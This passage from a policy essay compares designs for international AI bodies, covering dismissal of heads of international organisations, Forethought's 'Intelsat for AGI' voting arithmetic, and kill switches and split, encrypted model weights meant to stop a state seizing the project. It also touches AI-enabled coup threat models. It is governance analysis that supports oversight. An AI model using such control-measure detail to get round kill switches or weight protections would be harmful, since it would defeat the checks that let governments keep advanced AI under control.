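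Funders also have an opportunity to replace a head when a term ends. In November 1996, 14 of the Security Council's 15 members supported a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali. The United States, which then owed the UN more than a billion dollars, vetoed him.

States can also leave an organisation, even while it is investigating them. Hours after the vote on Khan, Venezuela, where the ICC had an open investigation, announced that it would withdraw. Three days later Chad became the fifth country in recent months to begin leaving, after Venezuela, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, according to The Straits Times' *International Criminal Court faces challenging search for new prosecutor* (2026). The ICC's members cannot make up for this lost support by winning a vote. The United States never joined the court and so had no vote on Khan, but it has imposed sanctions on court staff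 and announced a campaign to "dismantle" the threat it sees in the court.

These pressures are sometimes proper. A government that pays for a badly run organisation has good reason to object, and the threat to stop paying may be the only check on a head whom members cannot formally dismiss. Such pressure is more dangerous when the funder is also subject to inspection, as the country with the leading AI companies would be if it were the main funder of an AI agency.

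### Does a fixed term protect an inspector?

Researchers can study how national leaders lose power using Archigos, a dataset of rulers since 1875. Counts for international organisations are much rarer, but the five offices discussed here have had only about 30 former holders, few enough to tally. Member states dismissed two of them in mid-term, Bustani and Khan. Amano of the IAEA and Dag Hammarskjöld of the UN died in office. Lie and Santer resigned under pressure, and vetoes stopped Kurt Waldheim in 1981 and Boutros-Ghali in 1996 from serving another term. Most of the others completed their terms or left by choice. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and some who seemed to leave by choice may have been pressured to go.

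Mohamed ElBaradei's case suggests that a fixed term can protect an inspector. In March 2003, as director general of the IAEA, he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The American government disliked this at least as much as Bustani's overtures to Iraq, but it waited until ElBaradei's second term was ending and then opposed a third. It could not get the third of the board it needed to block him, and in June 2005 it joined the other members in reappointing him.

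Neither organisation's charter had a procedure for dismissal, so the rules do not explain why the OPCW's members improvised a way to remove their head in 2002 while the IAEA's members did not try. The difference was probably political. ElBaradei was better known, and by 2003 many governments were angry about the Iraq war. A charter with no removal rule therefore protects the head less than it appears to, because a determined majority can invent a procedure without the grounds, hearing or minimum number of votes that the ICC's members had to respect.

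An inspector who is secure in office can still be shut out. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's government accused Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, of bias. It could not remove him, but in July it suspended cooperation with his agency, and inspectors left the country.

Grossi is also one of the eight candidates for Secretary-General. He needs the approval of five governments that sit on his agency's board, while the agency is reporting on wars and nuclear disputes that involve some of them. I know of no sign that this has changed his reports. But although a fixed term protects inspectors from losing their current job, they still depend on governments if they want a better one. The ICC's members removed one source of that dependence by making the prosecutor's nine-year term non-renewable. A ban on seeking another elected international post until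 a year or two after leaving would remove more of it, although it might deter some able candidates.

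## How should an international AI body be built?

The two newest international AI bodies can advise governments and coordinate their work, but neither can inspect a company or stop a model. Several people have proposed stronger bodies. Nobody runs one yet, so it is still possible to debate the rules without arguing about a particular leader.

### What exists now

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that the organization had 38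 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify the treaty. The United States has not joined.

WAICO's treaty creates only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and elects its own chairperson, and a Secretariat that carries those decisions out (Magliveras, 2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. A deadlock in the Council would delay a technical standard, which is far less serious than a deadlock over a dangerous model.

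The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, according to UN India (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In June the panel warned that AI might do catastrophic damage, whether or not anyone misuses it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Like the UN's climate panel, it summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, but the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2.

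On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to negotiate a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked for the framework within a year.

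The list leaves open who the evaluators would be, who would appoint them and what would happen if a company refused to cooperate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to his deadline.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants any government that buys access to a model to have, as a condition of the sale, the power to cut it off in an emergency. Small countries could use this power without any new agency. It would protect Barbados from a model that Barbados uses, but not from a hacker using the same model elsewhere.

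### The 52 percent design

The most detailed proposal for an international body that builds AI is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and colleagues' work on AI-enabled coups. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite network, and expects many of the details to be wrong.

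The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to making advanced chips. Members would pay for the project, hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and stop training the most powerful models outside it. Countries that stayed out but also stopped such training would count as "in good standing" and get a share of the profits and cheap access to models. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

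Votes would be based on share ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages. Companies could buy these shares but could not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would hold a majority by itself, so it could pass or block any of these decisions. Major decisions, such as what goals to give an AI, when to deploy it and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

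If all 100 points count, two thirds is 66.7, so the United States needs 14.7 more. The other founders' 15 points would be just enough, but only if all eight agreed. The United States could also seek votes from the other countries. It could always block a major decision, because its opponents have at most 48 points.

Forethought does not specify whether unsold or company-owned shares count towards the total. If they do not, the American share of the votes rises.

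| Which points count | US share of the votes | Further points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except 10 that companies have bought | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States has two thirds of the votes by itself once 22 of the 23 points for sale are unsold or held by companies. On this reading it would start in that position, since the shares go on sale gradually. The last row is possible because Forethought gives board seats only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, and most countries in good standing would have far less.

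The founders' agreement would then be the only check on major decisions. It is a strong check, because four of the nine founders could block a decision even if they held only a few points between them. However, it appears only in Forethought's description of the plan. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes, so a government that adopted the text as written could give the United States complete control without realizing it.

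The plan also does not name an executive head. Its list of major decisions does not include dismissing one, so presumably only the United States could do so, and it could do so alone. The chief executive of whichever company got the contract would hold much of the day-to-day power. The draft treaty makes the choice of company a major decision, so the United States could keep a contractor that every other member wanted to replace. The contractor's chief executive would also answer to the company's board, which might disagree with the project's board about a release.

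Forethought proposes physical checks as well as votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them into parts, so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres after the project succeeds.

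It is unclear whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, a much greater power than its votes would give it. If all nine had to agree, the switches would be useless against an American takeover. Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use, because the project must decrypt a model somewhere to run it.

### What happened at Intelsat

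The original Intelsat began with a still larger American majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its history. In August 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The United States wanted to succeed in the space race, gain influence in the developing world and prevent the telephone company AT&T from having a monopoly. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements.

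Votes depended on how much international telephone traffic each country had. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the vote and could never fall below 50.5 percent, however many countries joined. On 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 points from other members, so it had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

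The United States needed about 31 percent of the other members' votes to carry an important decision, almost the same share as in the AGI plan, which requires 14.7 points out of 48. The AGI plan lacks the 60-day rule, which gave members time to bargain and then made agreement easier to reach.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Its members made most decisions unanimously, although the United States could have won many votes alone. Perhaps the Americans compromised because they needed foreign governments to build or allow ground stations.

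COMSAT managed the system and also represented the United States on the governing committee, so the majority owner effectively supplied the executive. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and phased out COMSAT's management role by 1979.

The United States had promised to renegotiate in exchange for favourable interim terms. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, so the other members had good reason to think they would bargain from a stronger position later. Forethought copies this commitment to renegotiate by requiring a permanent agreement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

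The smaller members of an AGI body could lose bargaining power over time. If AI speeds up AI research, the American lead may grow, and the allies would be asking for a larger say when the United States needed them less. They would be safer if the first treaty fixed the later American share and the date it took effect.

The allies have more to bargain with today than they had in 1964. As Forethought points out, the United States could build satellites alone, but it depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC for most of the chips. But advanced AI has greater military value than communications satellites, which makes the United States less likely to share control of it. One successful organisation is weak evidence for this design, especially since nobody could use communications satellites to take over a country.

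### Four other designs

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for people who want governments to build AI together without one country in charge. Its member states pool money for machines that none of them would build alone, and each has one vote on its Council. The founding convention bans military work and requires CERN to publish its results. It also lets the Council dismiss the director-general by a vote of two thirds of all member states. The IAEA's founders included no procedure for removing its head.

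A laboratory that published everything would be a poor place to build dangerous AI, so some proposals keep the shared laboratory but drop the openness. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a highly secure laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be much more powerful than CERN, because physicists who dislike a decision at CERN can work elsewhere.

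An inspectorate would leave companies to build AI and would check what they do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with the right to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use.

No country has a veto on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. But it can do little to punish a state beyond referring it to the UN Security Council, where both countries have vetoes. The five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, also choose which of their sites to open to inspectors. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption would be nearly pointless, because companies in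 those two countries train most of the largest models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, wants to stop its development for now. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's draft treaty would require permission. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them, and some kinds of research would be forbidden. The plan needs far more trust, or far more inspection, than the others. It also needs China from the start, whereas Forethought would only invite China to join later.

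The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the opposite approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He would let private companies keep building advanced AI under the host country's regulation, but would open their shares to investors and governments around the world. Company law already exists, so this could start quickly, and foreign shareholders would have a reason to want the companies to succeed.

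Bostrom's model would give foreigners some control only if their shares carried votes. Anthropic's stock market listing in November is a partial test of the model. Investors in many countries can now buy a claim on the company's profits, but they cannot outvote the founders or the trust. On the same terms, the model would spread profits more widely without changing who holds power.

### Comparing the five designs

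The four tests below come from the evidence on governments, and the table's entries are inferences. The laboratory is assumed to have CERN's rules, and the inspectorate is assumed to have the IAEA's.

| Design | How much can the strongest member win? | What happens in deadlock? | How do members remove the head? | Can two bodies claim the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Every ordinary decision, and a block on the rest | No deployment, but training can continue | Unsaid; the plan names no head | Yes, the project's board and the contractor's |
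| CERN-style laboratory | One vote, plus the threat to withdraw its money | New projects wait | Two thirds of all member states | Unsaid for the laboratory and its host government |
| IAEA-style inspectorate | No veto on the board; a veto over enforcement if it is a permanent member of the Security Council | The activity under dispute continues | No procedure | Yes, the board and the Security Council |
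| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Either leading state could wreck the agreement by leaving | The limits on training stay | Should not copy the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have no procedure | Yes in practice, if the United States and China disagree |
| Open global investment | The host government can overrule the company | Managers carry on | The company's board, unless a founder controls it | Yes, the board and the host government |

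None of the designs passes all four tests. Intelsat for AGI has the clearest voting rules and does worst on concentration of power. CERN's rules are the best on paper, but they have never had to control anything that a member state wanted to seize. Under Forethought's plan, deadlock would stop the project from deploying a model but not from training a more capable one, because training is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore keep improving a model that its partners would not agree to release.

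The host government appears in two of the five rows because a company or laboratory has to be located in some country. The American order that took Anthropic's two best models offline in June 2026 showed how quickly a host can act. A treaty could forbid the host to do this to the project, but only the host's own courts could enforce that promise quickly.

### Strong direction or strong checks?

Forethought gives three main reasons for letting the United States decide most things. The United States could act faster than a committee, which matters if rivals outside the project are close behind. A project with fewer decision-makers is easier to protect from spies. And the United States could build AGI alone, so it would probably refuse to join a project in which others could outvote it on everything. The 1962 Intelsat negotiations support this last point, since American officials kept them away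 from the UN partly because developing countries would have wanted one vote for each nation. At the Security Council in September 2025, an American official rejected any attempt by international bodies to exercise centralised control over AI.

The first reason for checks is that the project itself could make a coup easier. Davidson and colleagues argue that a single leading AI project has this effect, and a project with a legal monopoly would be one. Forethought accepts the risk because it expects the other members to demand safeguards. It also thinks that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy acting alone. It reasons that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is safer than a leader picked at random. But if one country holds 52 percent of the votes, its leader decides alone, whether or not that leader is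 typical. The argument therefore applies to a coalition only if the other members can together outvote the largest one.

The need for speed is a better reason to let one person stop something than to let one person start it. The head of the project could have the power to halt a training run or cut off a model at once, while any release, or any run beyond an agreed size, would need broad consent. This would slow the project only at the steps where a mistake would be hardest to undo. The delays would be a serious drawback if a rival outside the project, as China might be, were only months behind, because each one would use up part of the lead.

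The United States may also agree to join with a smaller share of the votes than Forethought assumes. A member with just over a third of the votes can block any decision that needs two thirds. With 40 percent, its maximum share in Intelsat after 1973, the United States could still block any model deployment or treaty change. It would need partners to pass ordinary decisions such as the budget. Whether an American president would accept that is unknown, and the United States accepted 40 percent of Intelsat only when its lead was already shrinking. A compromise would be to start the United States at 52 percent and require the founders' agreement on more decisions, including new training runs and the choice of the head.

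### An inspectorate and a builder need different rules

An international body that builds AI should not train or release a model unless its members agree. One that inspects AI companies should go ahead with an inspection even when its members disagree, because allies of the country under inspection could otherwise block it.

Arms-control treaties differ on whether an inspection goes ahead by default. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can request a surprise "challenge" inspection of another. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, which takes three quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it. The nuclear test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, requires 30 of its council's 51 members to vote for an inspection, so 22 can prevent one by abstaining. An AI inspectorate should copy the chemical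 weapons rule.

The favourable default has not been enough on its own, since no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI inspectorate would do better to make most inspections routine, so that sending inspectors does not amount to an accusation.

Reversing the default, so that penalties take effect unless members vote to stop them, can also get around a veto on enforcement. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could complain that Iran was breaking its commitments, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and Russia and China could not stop it, though they disputed its legality. An AI treaty could bring trade restrictions into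 force automatically after a serious finding, unless two thirds of the members voted against them. Automatic penalties are dangerous if the finding is wrong, so the inspected state would need a quick hearing before independent experts.

The heads of the two bodies should also have different job protections. The head of an inspectorate needs strong protection because inspectors have to displease powerful members. A single long term, dismissal only for stated misconduct, and a minimum number of votes for removal would have made it much harder to remove José Bustani from the OPCW in 2002. The head of a builder might control the most powerful AI in the world. Members should be able to dismiss that person for loss of trust alone, by a majority that no single country holds, and a named deputy should be ready to take over.

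Forethought's draft treaty would have the organisation build AGI and also approve other members' large training runs. The organisation would then have a reason to refuse its competitors, and nobody outside it would check its own project. The IAEA has a milder form of this conflict, because it promotes and inspects nuclear power but does not build reactors to sell.

A separate inspectorate and builder could quarrel over who has final authority, which is the main argument for combining them. Giving each body different decisions would limit such disputes. The inspectorate would decide only whether a model or training run met the agreed safety standard, and its finding would bind the builder until independent experts overturned it. The builder would decide everything else, including whether to use a model that had passed. Neither would appoint the other's head or set its budget.

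An inspectorate is also easier to start. António Guterres has already called for independent evaluation, which would be the beginnings of one, and governments could agree on evaluators long before they agreed on who may halt a model. If the treaty gave the evaluators access to models and let them publish their findings without a vote, no member could suppress a report by blocking consensus. A company or its government could still refuse access, so other countries would need to make access a condition for selling AI in their markets. Emmanuel Macron made a similar proposal at the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to enter those markets. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.
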